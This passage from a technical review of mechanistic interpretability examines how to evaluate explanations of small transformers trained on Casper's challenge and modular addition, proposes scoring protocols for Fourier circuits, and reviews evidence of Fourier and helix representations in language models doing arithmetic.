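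The network did more than memorise the training pairs, because it also labels about 97 percent of the unseen pairs correctly. It must be filling those in from the examples it has seen, and on this task such interpolation is enough to reach that accuracy. A simple program could use the order of the numbers and place each switch in a row halfway between the nearest training examples on either side. If the training pairs were a random half of the table, this program would mislabel about two thirds of a pair per switch on average. Even with two switches in every row, it would label about 97.6 percent of the unseen pairs correctly. The transformer's task is harder, since it has to learn from the labels that 64 and 65 behave alike, but its accuracy on unseen pairs is still not evidence that it learned Casper's program.

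### The causal scrubbing tests

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation with causal scrubbing, swapping activations between inputs. Their explanation allows several swaps:

- Values along the other 126 directions can come from any input, because only two directions matter.
- A value along one of the two main directions can come from any input on the same side of the threshold, because each filter is either on or off.
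- If one filter is off, the value for the other can come from any input, because the answer is 0 either way.

| Swaps | Frozen attention | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| All but two directions | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All but two directions, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Every swap that the explanation allows | 88.8% | 94.1% |

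They describe these figures as accuracy on Casper's labels, with a maximum of 92.9 percent for the frozen network and 98.6 percent for the full one. But 99.3 percent is above the full network's maximum. To reach it, the swaps would have had to correct about half of that network's errors without causing new ones, which is very unlikely when most of the swapped values come from random inputs.

In their summary, however, they define performance as the share of labels that match those of the unmodified full network. The figures probably follow this definition, because the maximum would then be 100 percent for the full network and 92.9 percent for the frozen network, which is how often the two agree. (The frozen network's accuracy on Casper's labels is 92.7 percent.) If so, the explanation loses about 6 percentage points on the full network, not the 4 that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn mention.

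Agreement with the network is also a better measure here than average loss, because better results on some inputs can cancel worse results on others in an average. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that this cancellation happens mainly when the original network is imperfect, as this one is.

The tests cover only the steps from the vector after attention to the answer, so they don't check how the embedding and attention produce that vector. They also can't check details that the explanation leaves out. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a program that tests whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. Causal scrubbing fully accepts the explanation that the program tests whether x₀ is greater than x₁, which always gives the same result for positive numbers. Similarly, the claim that the MLP computes an AND can pass no matter how its 1,024 neurons compute it.

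### Solved, with an asterisk

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could read the program from the weights because the network had not learned it. They therefore did not see this as a failure of interpretability. They wanted to know what the network was doing, and had worked out most of it.

On ordinary inputs, Casper's program predicts the network's behaviour slightly better than their explanation does, which they also did not expect. The program agrees with the full network on 98.6 percent of pairs, while the best boundaries they drew using the two directions agree on 97.4 percent. Their explanation is more useful for predicting what happens when someone changes an activation, because the program doesn't refer to anything inside the network. The program also fails to predict any of the network's 180 or so errors.

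Casper accepted the solution with a qualification, because it did not include the program he had asked for. He also wished it had explained why the errors cluster along the curved boundaries in the picture. He took the result as evidence that networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, and argued that we should expect little progress from trying to understand larger networks as thoroughly as we understand the modular addition transformers.

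That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network. His own image network had learned a compact rule, and transformers trained on modular addition regularly learn to compute with waves. Interpolation also works so well on the secret program that the second network would have improved little by learning anything more elaborate.

### A second look at the same network

Goldstein's *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (July 2023) proposed a more orderly explanation, in which the network learns, for each x, the values of y at which the label switches. For x = 40 the cutoff is 64.5, so y − 64.5 is negative for y up to 64 and positive from 65.

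To see whether this could work, he set the weights of a small transformer by hand. It labels all 12,769 pairs correctly. Because he chose the weights, we know that the network uses cutoffs and has no step that calculates x^1.5 or takes a square root. So a network can have perfect accuracy without following the program that produced its labels.

The hand-built network doesn't show that Casper's network works the same way. Goldstein compared the two networks using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a network's answer from a weighted sum of its activations. Given the vector after attention, the probe predicted 85.2 percent of the trained network's labels but only 75.5 percent of the hand-built one's. He then changed how the hand-built network combined x and y, which raised its figure to 84.0 percent. The closer match is weak support for the revised version because he made the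 change after seeing the mismatch. He said the experiments had made him slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

He was surprised that the probe did not do better on the trained network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula may explain why. The pairs that pass both filters lie in one corner of a plane, and a single straight boundary cannot separate a corner from the rest.

In a later, longer analysis, Goldstein found that attention mattered more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. With all eight heads frozen, the network agreed with the original on 92.9 percent of pairs. Leaving one head unfrozen raised this to 97.1 percent, and leaving two unfrozen raised it to 98.9 percent. His evidence suggested that the first of these heads mainly brings in information about y. He also found that the network made no mistakes on rows with a single label and tended to make the most on rows with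 two switches.

The two explanations partly overlap. In row 42, the label is 1 when y is above one cutoff and below another, which two filters joined by an AND can express. Row 44 is harder to express this way because it has ones at both ends. If y's contribution to each filter only rises or only falls, an AND can produce just one unbroken block of ones. Goldstein's explanation allows for such rows by letting neurons push the output in opposite directions for different parts of a row. Testing both explanations on these rows might help decide between them. Goldstein was not certain that his was even partly right, and pointed out that there is no solution manual to check it against.

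### How an assumed answer produces wrong marks

Suppose that Casper's transformer were part of a benchmark, with the secret program as the reference answer. The table compares the marks that three possible answers would get with what we know about the network:

| Answer | Mark against the program | Fit to the network |
|---|---|---|
| The secret program | Right | Matches 98.6% of labels, but nobody has found its steps in the weights |
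| Two filters joined by an AND | Wrong | Supported by interventions, but incomplete |
| Cutoffs for each row | Wrong | Plausible, but not settled |

A benchmark that assumes a network uses the algorithm its task suggests can therefore make two kinds of marking error. It can reject a correct finding because the network doesn't do what the designer expected, or accept an answer because it matches the designer's expectation, even if the method learned nothing about the network. Casper's image challenge came close to the second error. Casper had given the reference picture as a hint, and one person found the labelling function by playing with the model, without analysing its internals.

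Together, these errors can lower a method's score as the method improves. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 networks don't use the official algorithm. A method that is right about the other 80 but mistakes half of the 20 for the official algorithm scores 90. If it is improved until it identifies all 100 correctly, its score drops to 80. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because the answer key would repeat the same mistake.

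Researchers who study explanations of individual predictions have met the same problem. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that when the reference answer comes from synthetic data, evaluators can blame an explanation for the model's inaccuracy. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compared the regions of chest X-rays highlighted by one explanation method, Grad-CAM, with regions that people had marked. The hit rate was 0.11 for one network, 0.58 for another and 0.03 for a third, although all three classified the images about equally well. Since the method was the same each time, these scores reflect the networks more than Grad-CAM.

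Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore derive their ground truth from the model's behaviour. They remove one part of an input, such as the wings in a picture of a bird, and record how much the model's output changes. This measures how much the model relies on that part, even if it shouldn't. It doesn't show how the model combines the parts, so a circuit benchmark also needs interventions inside the network.

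Published circuits can lead to the same errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 with those in earlier circuit studies. One study had described an attention head as attending to the previous token (a word or word fragment). The agent did not consistently find this pattern, which would have lowered its benchmark score. But in a check of 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

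They also found that Claude could list the heads in one of the published circuits and their functions without running any experiments. To see how much this affected the results, they mixed noise into the evidence the agent received. Its accuracy fell substantially only when noise made up more than 70 percent of the mixture. At lower levels, the agent may have been remembering the answer or still able to use the evidence despite the noise. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* likewise warns that leaked answers can invalidate a benchmark's results. Leakage is an obvious risk with modular addition because so many articles describe the Fourier solution.

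### Checks on each trained network

To avoid these errors, benchmark designers need to establish the reference circuit separately for each trained network, before they run the methods they want to compare. They can start by recording the network's logits for every input. The reference should describe these outputs, including the mistakes. If a network gets some pairs wrong, a formula that is always right cannot fully describe it.

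They should then list several algorithms that could produce similar outputs, including interpolation and a stored table as well as the expected algorithm, and find interventions for which their predictions differ. For a Fourier network, removing the key frequencies helps rule out a stored table, and the Pizza diagnostics help show how the network combines its inputs. For Casper's transformer, researchers could shift the vector along one filter's direction by a fixed amount. The filter explanation predicts which labels should change, whereas the secret program makes no prediction about this shift.

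Each test needs a stated reference and a maximum, to avoid the confusion over the 99.3 percent, and a comparison with an explanation known to be wrong. With only two labels, always giving the more common one is right at least half the time, so 94 percent is less impressive than it would be with 113 possible answers. Running the same swaps with two random directions in place of the two filters would show how much of the 94 percent depends on finding the right ones.

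Researchers who simplify a network to understand it should measure what the simplification changes. Freezing the attention in Casper's transformer changed about 7 percent of its labels, or roughly 900 pairs. A benchmark could use the frozen network as its test case, since that network was analysed in most detail. If it uses the full network, the reference explanation must also cover what attention contributes. Unfreezing the heads one at a time, as Goldstein did, is an easy way to find out which heads to examine.

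The tests should also cover every step from the input to the answer, because evidence about the MLP can't confirm a claim about the embedding. Ideally, a second team should analyse the network without seeing the first team's explanation. If the teams disagree, they can look for an intervention for which their explanations imply different results.

Some networks will still have parts that nobody can explain. Dropping these networks would leave the benchmark with networks that are unusually easy to explain, so it may be better to keep them and score only the parts that have passed the tests. For Casper's transformer, a method could get credit for finding the two directions and predicting the effect of changes along them. The roles of attention and individual neurons would not be scored until someone establishes them, and a method that returned the secret program would get credit only for identifying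 the task.

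## Scoring interpretability methods against a known Fourier circuit

Even a correct reference circuit is hard to use for scoring interpretability methods, because the methods rarely describe a network in the same terms as the circuit. Few studies have tried this on modular addition. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) ran one of the more detailed tests in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They trained five transformers on addition modulo 113 and checked whether a new method could separate the Fourier components inside them.

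### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a set of axes for describing a layer's activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for features in directions that combine neurons. They assume a layer has no more features than dimensions.

The method first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance. Then, working backwards from the output, it calculates for every input how much each feature in the next layer would change if the current activations moved slightly in each direction. It rotates the axes to line up with the directions that have the largest effects, and drops those with no effect. This removes directions that vary a lot but have no influence on later layers,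 which PCA alone would keep.

The features become the nodes of a graph, with connections weighted by how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer. A clustering algorithm then groups the nodes into modules.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the Fourier transform to label each feature with its frequencies. Ideally, every feature would affect the output and contain a single frequency, the graph would need few connections, and each frequency would have its own module. They used PCA as the baseline:

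| Result for the five networks | LIB | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features after the attention layer | 3 | about 14 |
| Top features with one frequency (over 90 percent of variance) | 74 of 150 | 68 of 150 |
| The same without the fifth network | 61 of 120 | 63 of 120 |
| Networks where it needed fewer connections across attention | 5 | 0 |
| Networks where it needed fewer connections across the MLP | 3 | 2 |

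LIB was clearly better than PCA at removing directions the network doesn't use. Its small lead in separating frequencies comes from one network, where it found 13 single-frequency features and PCA found 5, so it was not clearly better at that task. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in one network, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe that network as cherry-picked and had adjusted a clustering setting for it. They conclude that the clustering does not work reliably.

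PCA may have done badly on the fifth network because it can mix frequencies of similar strength. Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings has the same weakness. In 575-lab's network for p = 113, the eight largest singular values of the embedding, which measure the strength of its main directions, are close together, ranging from 6.19 to 4.63. Plotting the embedding along the top two PCA directions, which hold 30 percent of the variance, gives a shapeless blob, although each of the four frequencies forms a clean circle in its own plane.

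The single-frequency count is also a limited test. A method could miss a key frequency and still get a perfect score, and the count doesn't depend on how the network combines a and b.

### Other methods tried on the task

Singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weights into perpendicular directions ordered by strength, recovers part of the structure in recurrent networks. In the repeated runs of *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, there were always twice as many significant directions as significant frequencies, as expected if each frequency has its own plane. But a single direction could still contain a few frequencies.

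*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests crosscoders on modular addition, though its main experiments are on small language models. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but describes several layers with one shared set of features. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* reported negative results for sparse autoencoders. Other published tests of sparse autoencoders on this task seem rare, as do tests of parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. There is too little evidence to rank the main methods on Fourier circuits.

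### Why single directions have no unique right answer

Suppose that a method finds exactly the right plane for frequency 14. The reference circuit describes this plane by two perpendicular directions of length 1, c for the cosine and s for the sine. A number with the angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ along them. The method instead returns

(c + s)/√2 and (s − c)/√2,

which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. The coordinates are now cos(θ − 45°) and sin(θ − 45°), so every number is still on the same circle and only the starting point for measuring angles has changed. The circuit's scores also stay the same if we measure the answers' angles from a point 90 degrees further round:

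cos((θ_a − 45°) + (θ_b − 45°) − (θ_c − 90°)) = cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The task gives no reason to prefer one starting point for the waves in a and b, because replacing a by a + 1 and b by b − 1 shifts them without changing the sum.

The neurons could still favour certain directions, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But He and colleagues found that the phases within each frequency group are spread uniformly, with nearly equal strengths. The networks of Yip and colleagues are less regular. The phases were roughly evenly spaced in 54 of the 100 networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In the other 46, clusters of phases might make some directions more important, but those directions need not be the cosine and sine axes.

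This is a problem for direction matching, a common way to score methods. Both *Sparse Transformer* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) use it. For each true direction, they take the highest cosine similarity with any returned direction. *Sparse Transformer* then averages these similarities. In the example, the highest similarity for both c and s is cos 45°, so a method that has recovered the plane perfectly scores only 0.71.

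Subspace overlap compares whole planes instead. Let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the true plane, and r₁ and r₂ the same for the returned plane. Then

overlap = 1/2 Σ (u_i · r_j)², with the sum over all four pairs.

In the example, each squared product is 1/2, so the overlap is 1, as it would be for any other rotation. Two random planes in 128 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.016.

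A method may return more than two directions, so the score also needs to penalise directions outside the plane. If the returned directions span m dimensions, we can take m perpendicular directions in that space and add up the squared products as before. Dividing by 2 gives the coverage of the true plane, and dividing by m gives the precision. These scores follow from the definitions:

| Returned directions | Direction matching | Coverage | Precision |
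|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c and s turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| −c and −s | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 36 directions in the plane, one every 10 degrees | over 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 random perpendicular directions | about 0.23 | 1 | 0.016 |

Direction matching makes more sense for the language model in *Sparse Transformer*, because each of its neurons switches on or off separately and has its own direction. There, a transcoder (like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input) scored 0.709 and a sparse autoencoder scored 0.465. The transcoder's score reflects a real mismatch with the neurons, even though a perfect answer can get the same score in a frequency plane.

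Each frequency has a unique correct plane, but no unique correct axes within it. Adding 1 to every number rotates points in the plane for frequency 14 by 14/113 of a turn and points in the plane for frequency 35 by 35/113, so it moves points out of any plane that mixes the two frequencies equally. If the two true planes are perpendicular, the mixed plane has an overlap of 0.5 with each. Subspace overlap therefore penalises mixing frequencies but not rotating the axes within one frequency's plane.

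In a real network, the cosine and sine directions may not be exactly perpendicular, so anyone scoring a method should replace them with perpendicular directions in the same plane before calculating the overlap. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) calculates both original directions from the embedding for each key frequency of Nanda and colleagues' main network and checks that they span a plane.

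### When a sparse autoencoder cuts the circle into arcs

A sparse autoencoder may not return a pair of axes, because it usually gives its directions only positive weights. Sums of positive multiples of c and s cover only a quarter of the circle, so the autoencoder would need four directions (c, −c, s and −s), with two of them active for most numbers.

If it spreads more directions around the circle, a single active one can approximate each number. Each direction is then responsible for an arc. With M evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the fraction of variance explained is

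1/2 + (M/4π) sin(2π/M).

If a sparse autoencoder represents each point on a circle using only the nearest of several evenly spaced directions, it captures 82 percent of the variance with 4 directions, 95 percent with 8 and 99 percent with 16. Since training rewards having few active directions, the autoencoder may learn many directions that each cover a small arc instead of the circle's two axes.

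In the extreme case, an autoencoder could give each number its own direction. The embedding contains only 113 number vectors, so 113 directions, with one active at a time, would be enough to explain 100 percent of the variance. The result would be a lookup table that doesn't identify any frequencies.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related problem with transcoders, which can split a computation such as addition into very fine pieces. It also describes a preliminary proposal to represent the computation instead with a set of linear maps, only a few of which are active on any input.

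Arcs are a correct but incomplete description. If their directions lie in the plane for frequency 14, the method has found the right plane, but it has used eight or sixteen features where two axes would do, and its output may not show that the features form a circle. A fair score would give credit for the plane, with the number of features reported separately, and further credit if the method also grouped the arcs and ordered them correctly around the circle.

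Direction matching can't make these distinctions. It gives 36 unconnected arcs almost full marks, and a correct pair of axes 0.71.

If the scorer uses the known planes to group the arcs, the method's score benefits from information the method did not find. The scorer should therefore fix the grouping rule in advance, and also apply it to the same number of random directions to measure how much the grouping raises the score.

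### Why scores need random controls

Korznikov and colleagues show that a good score can be misleading without a control. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The directions each one recovered were mostly those that were most often active.

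They then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true directions. For comparison, they also trained versions in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them:

| Score | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
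| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An autoencoder can therefore achieve most of what these scores measure without fully learned directions. The baselines are partly trained, though. In all of them, training adjusts parts of the autoencoder other than the directions, and one type also lets each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point.

Scores for key frequencies also need to be compared with chance. If a network has 5 key frequencies out of 56, a method that guesses 5 at random will find 9 percent of them on average. Random guessing works much better with a small modulus. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses addition modulo 31 for its frequency tests, which has only 15 frequencies. It measures how many of the strongest input frequencies a network needs to keep 95 percent of its accuracy, and the average was 6.7 for ordinary training and 9.3 for another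 learning rule. If 7 frequencies are right, guessing 7 at random would find 47 percent of them on average. The paper therefore also keeps or removes randomly drawn frequencies, averaging over 20 draws for each network.

Fuentes and colleagues moved one input slightly within its frequency plane and measured how much the MLP's contribution to the logits departed from an ideal multiplication. They used random planes and an untrained network as controls. Their measure is 0 for ideal multiplication and has a median of 1 for one type of random map. The medians for the five key planes were between 0.30 and 0.44, while the median for 20 random planes was 0.70. But three of the random planes fell within the range of the key planes, so a low value alone does not identify a key plane.

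Training lowered the typical value across the five frequencies from 0.94 to 0.39, but the value for frequency 52 barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.400. Anyone who looked only at frequency 52 in the trained network might have credited training with a property that the untrained network already had.

### A protocol for marking

Each reference circuit has to be tied to a specific set of trained weights, because training again with the same random seed can produce a different circuit. 575-lab trained a network for p = 113 twice with the same settings, seed and data, and got five key frequencies in one run and four in the other. It attributes this to small GPU rounding differences that grew over 40,000 steps.

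A benchmark could then give separate marks for three parts of the circuit:

| Part | What to score | Mistakes the score should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Share of key frequencies found, and share of reported frequencies that are correct | Strong waves that the network doesn't use, like the sixth in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network |
| Planes | Coverage and precision for each key frequency and layer | Mixed frequencies and needlessly large sets of directions |
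| Combining step | Predicted effects of interventions on the logits | The same formula for every network |

To score the combining step, the benchmark could test a method's predictions of how the right answer's lead depends on a − b, or of the effect of reversing the sign of the vector in one plane just before the MLP. It should compare these predictions with the network's measured responses, because even the original network departs from ideal multiplication. Fuentes and colleagues found that between 1 and 21 percent of sampled points, depending on the frequency, had their local orientation reversed, so that a small clockwise loop in the input produced an anticlockwise loop in the output. The benchmark's networks should include clear Pizzas and, if designers can find them, clear Clocks.

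Every method should also be tested on control networks. In a network with random weights, any key frequency a method reports is a false positive. Checkpoints from the memorisation phase are a harder test because the network has learned something, but not the full circuit. 575-lab provides 400 checkpoints for its p = 113 run. In that run, the network fits over 99 percent of its training pairs by epoch 136 but does not reach 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs until epoch 10,017.

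The checkpoint at epoch 1,000 is a better negative example than the one at epoch 4,100. At epoch 1,000, each of the four frequencies that later become key holds between 2.2 and 4.7 percent of the embedding's variance, compared with 1.8 percent if all 56 frequencies were equally strong. By epoch 4,100, one of the four already forms a clean circle, so a method that reports it is right about the weights, although the network may not use that frequency.

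Another control would test whether a method depends on prior knowledge of the task. Designers could shuffle the labels of the 113 numbers and rearrange the rows of the embedding and unembedding to match. The activations would contain the same planes, but their coordinates would no longer look like waves when plotted against the labels. PCA or a sparse autoencoder should do equally well on both versions, while a method that searches for sine waves would fail on the shuffled one, and an AI agent that had memorised the published solution might fail too.

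Designers should report results for each network as well as the average, since a single unusual network can decide a comparison, as it did with LIB and PCA. They should also hold out some networks until the methods are final, so that nobody can tune a clustering setting on the test cases.

### Compact proofs

Compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues applied to permutation groups, can also evaluate an explanation without a reference circuit. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the approach can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whichever method produced it.

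Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the approach on a different task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to.

To turn this explanation into a proof, they wrote programs that take a network's weights and calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that the bound holds for any weights, so a wrong explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. Wherever the explanation says nothing about part of the network, the program assumes that this part does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by the amount of calculation the program needs:

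| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one algebraic step | 2 million | 34.9% |

A fair score needs both columns, because running every input gives the best guarantee without requiring any understanding, and an empty proof is as short as possible but guarantees nothing. One explanation is clearly better than another if it gives a stronger guarantee with a proof of the same length, or an equally strong guarantee with a shorter proof. By this standard, we can't rank the first three proofs in the table, because each shorter proof also gives a weaker guarantee.

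More faithful explanations led to better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends on a single direction, which represents a number's size. These proofs gave stronger guarantees for networks that fit the assumption more closely.

This way of grading is useful for a task as well known as modular addition because it gives no credit for reciting the Clock formula. The formula alone doesn't limit what a particular set of weights might do. An explanation can shorten the proof only if it shows how those weights produce the result.

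However, the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. The last two proofs in the table leave about the same amount of the network unexplained, but one algebraic step doubles the guarantee. So when two methods are compared, the same person or program should turn both explanations into proofs.

Small errors can also accumulate. Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately and had to assume that all the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their numerical integration account of modular addition. For the groups of neurons where the actual errors were below 10 percent, the median bound on the main part of the error was 40 percent. A naive bound gave 85 percent, so the explanation deserves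 credit even though its guarantee is loose.

Writing proofs by hand for every network would be too slow for a large benchmark. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder. The method treats the features as if they acted separately, then bounds the error from their interactions. The guarantees are still useless for whole language models, though not for single MLP layers. Modular addition could be especially hard for this method. If the crosscoder has separate features for a and b, the proof needs to explain their joint effect in the MLP, but the method would count that effect as error.

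## Whether results on Fourier circuits carry over to language models

A benchmark of small Fourier networks is useful only if a method's score on it helps predict how well the method will work on larger models. In 2022, Neel Nanda guessed that "none of the Fourier stuff" would generalise to other problems. In a later review of the Nanda and Lieberum article, he wrote that his techniques were specific to modular addition and "not very useful on real models", though he hoped they would help explain how language models add. Researchers have since found periodic patterns in how language models add ordinary numbers, but they disagree about which algorithm the models use.

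### What changes in a language model

Nanda also warned that people underestimate how much harder real models are to interpret, even a language model with a single layer. He considers small language models decent stand-ins for the advanced systems he ultimately wants to understand, but he doesn't think networks trained on algorithmic tasks are, unless the task is designed to capture a property of real models.

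A modular addition network does only one task, so any part that affects its answers must be involved in addition. The parts of a language model have many uses. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) identified the neurons in Meta's Llama 3 8B that matter most for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other.

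Researchers can run a modular addition network on all 12,769 possible inputs. They can also test a language model on every sum of two numbers below 100, but not on every text in which such a sum might come up. The small network has room to represent its features separately, whereas superposition is probably common in language models. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, also has about 459,000 neurons to search, compared with 512 in the small network.

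Language models also train on far more varied data than the networks in grokking experiments. Nanda calls grokking a fragile state that depends on repeating the same examples many times, and says that slightly more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise immediately. When Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another language model, they found that its arithmetic neurons accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

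### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found Fourier features in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around and so give no obvious reason to put numbers on a circle. They had trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 percent of unseen sums right. When they read off an answer after each layer, the model seemed to approximate the sum first and then correct it. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum.

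They then wrote each layer's contribution to the logits as a sum of waves over the possible answers. The period of a wave is the number of steps before it repeats. Slow waves, with periods above about 10, raise the scores of all numbers near the answer. Fast waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, help pick out the last digit. Zhou and colleagues removed each kind in turn and measured the model's accuracy:

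| Layers changed | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore do most of the approximating, and the attention layers do most of the computing of the last digit. The errors fit this account. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100, and without fast waves in the attention layers it was off by less than 6. But the division isn't strict. Removing the fast waves from both kinds of layer lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points, while removing them from one kind at a time lowers it by only 21 and 2 points. The MLP layers seem to provide a partial backup for the attention layers, and a researcher who changed only one kind of layer at a time would miss this.

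These waves also have a different origin from those in small networks, which learn them from modular addition itself. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the waves came from training on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on addition alone, reached 94.4 percent accuracy without learning any fast waves. GPT-2-small reached only 54 percent from scratch, but it reached 100 percent in all five runs when given fixed number embeddings from a model that had already trained on ordinary text.

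*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why learning addition doesn't always lead to circular representations. If a model writes a long answer in blocks of three digits, each block is a sum modulo 1000, and training leads to circular representations. If the whole answer fits in one block, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the details of training.

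Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning them on addition, when the prompt included four worked examples. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's internals, but all its errors were multiples of 10, as were 93 percent of GPT-J's. This is weak evidence of waves in GPT-4, because a model that adds digit by digit would also be off by a multiple of 10 whenever it got the last digit right but another digit wrong.

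### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the models' internal representation of each number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole description a helix, the shape made by combining a circle with a steady rise.

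To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations for that number with the helix's approximation for a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer for a went up. For comparison, they also used a's original activations and an approximation from PCA. These are the largest effects at any layer:

| Task | Original activations | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
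| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix produces 86 percent of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so the result isn't just due to having nine adjustable directions. But PCA does better on the last three tasks, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in ways the helix leaves out. Testing only addition and subtraction would have made the helix look more complete than it is.

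The periods are easier to guess than the frequencies in small networks, which vary with the random seed. The periods in language models match our decimal notation, and much the same ones turn up in model after model. If the four periods have equal strength, a wrong answer scores as follows (calculated from the cosines; the right answer scores 4):

| Period | Off by 1 | Off by 5 | Off by 10 | Off by 100 |
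|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.12 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores nearly as high as the right one, which fits the errors that Zhou and colleagues observed. An answer that is off by 100 scores the same as the right one, so the model needs something else, such as the linear component of the helix, to tell 14 from 114.

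Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza. Testing pairs of numbers that differ by 5 could tell them apart. These pairs sit opposite each other on the circle with period 10, so an ideal Pizza would get no signal from that circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B.

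### One algorithm or many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They describe arithmetic in these models as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each raise the scores of some answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even.

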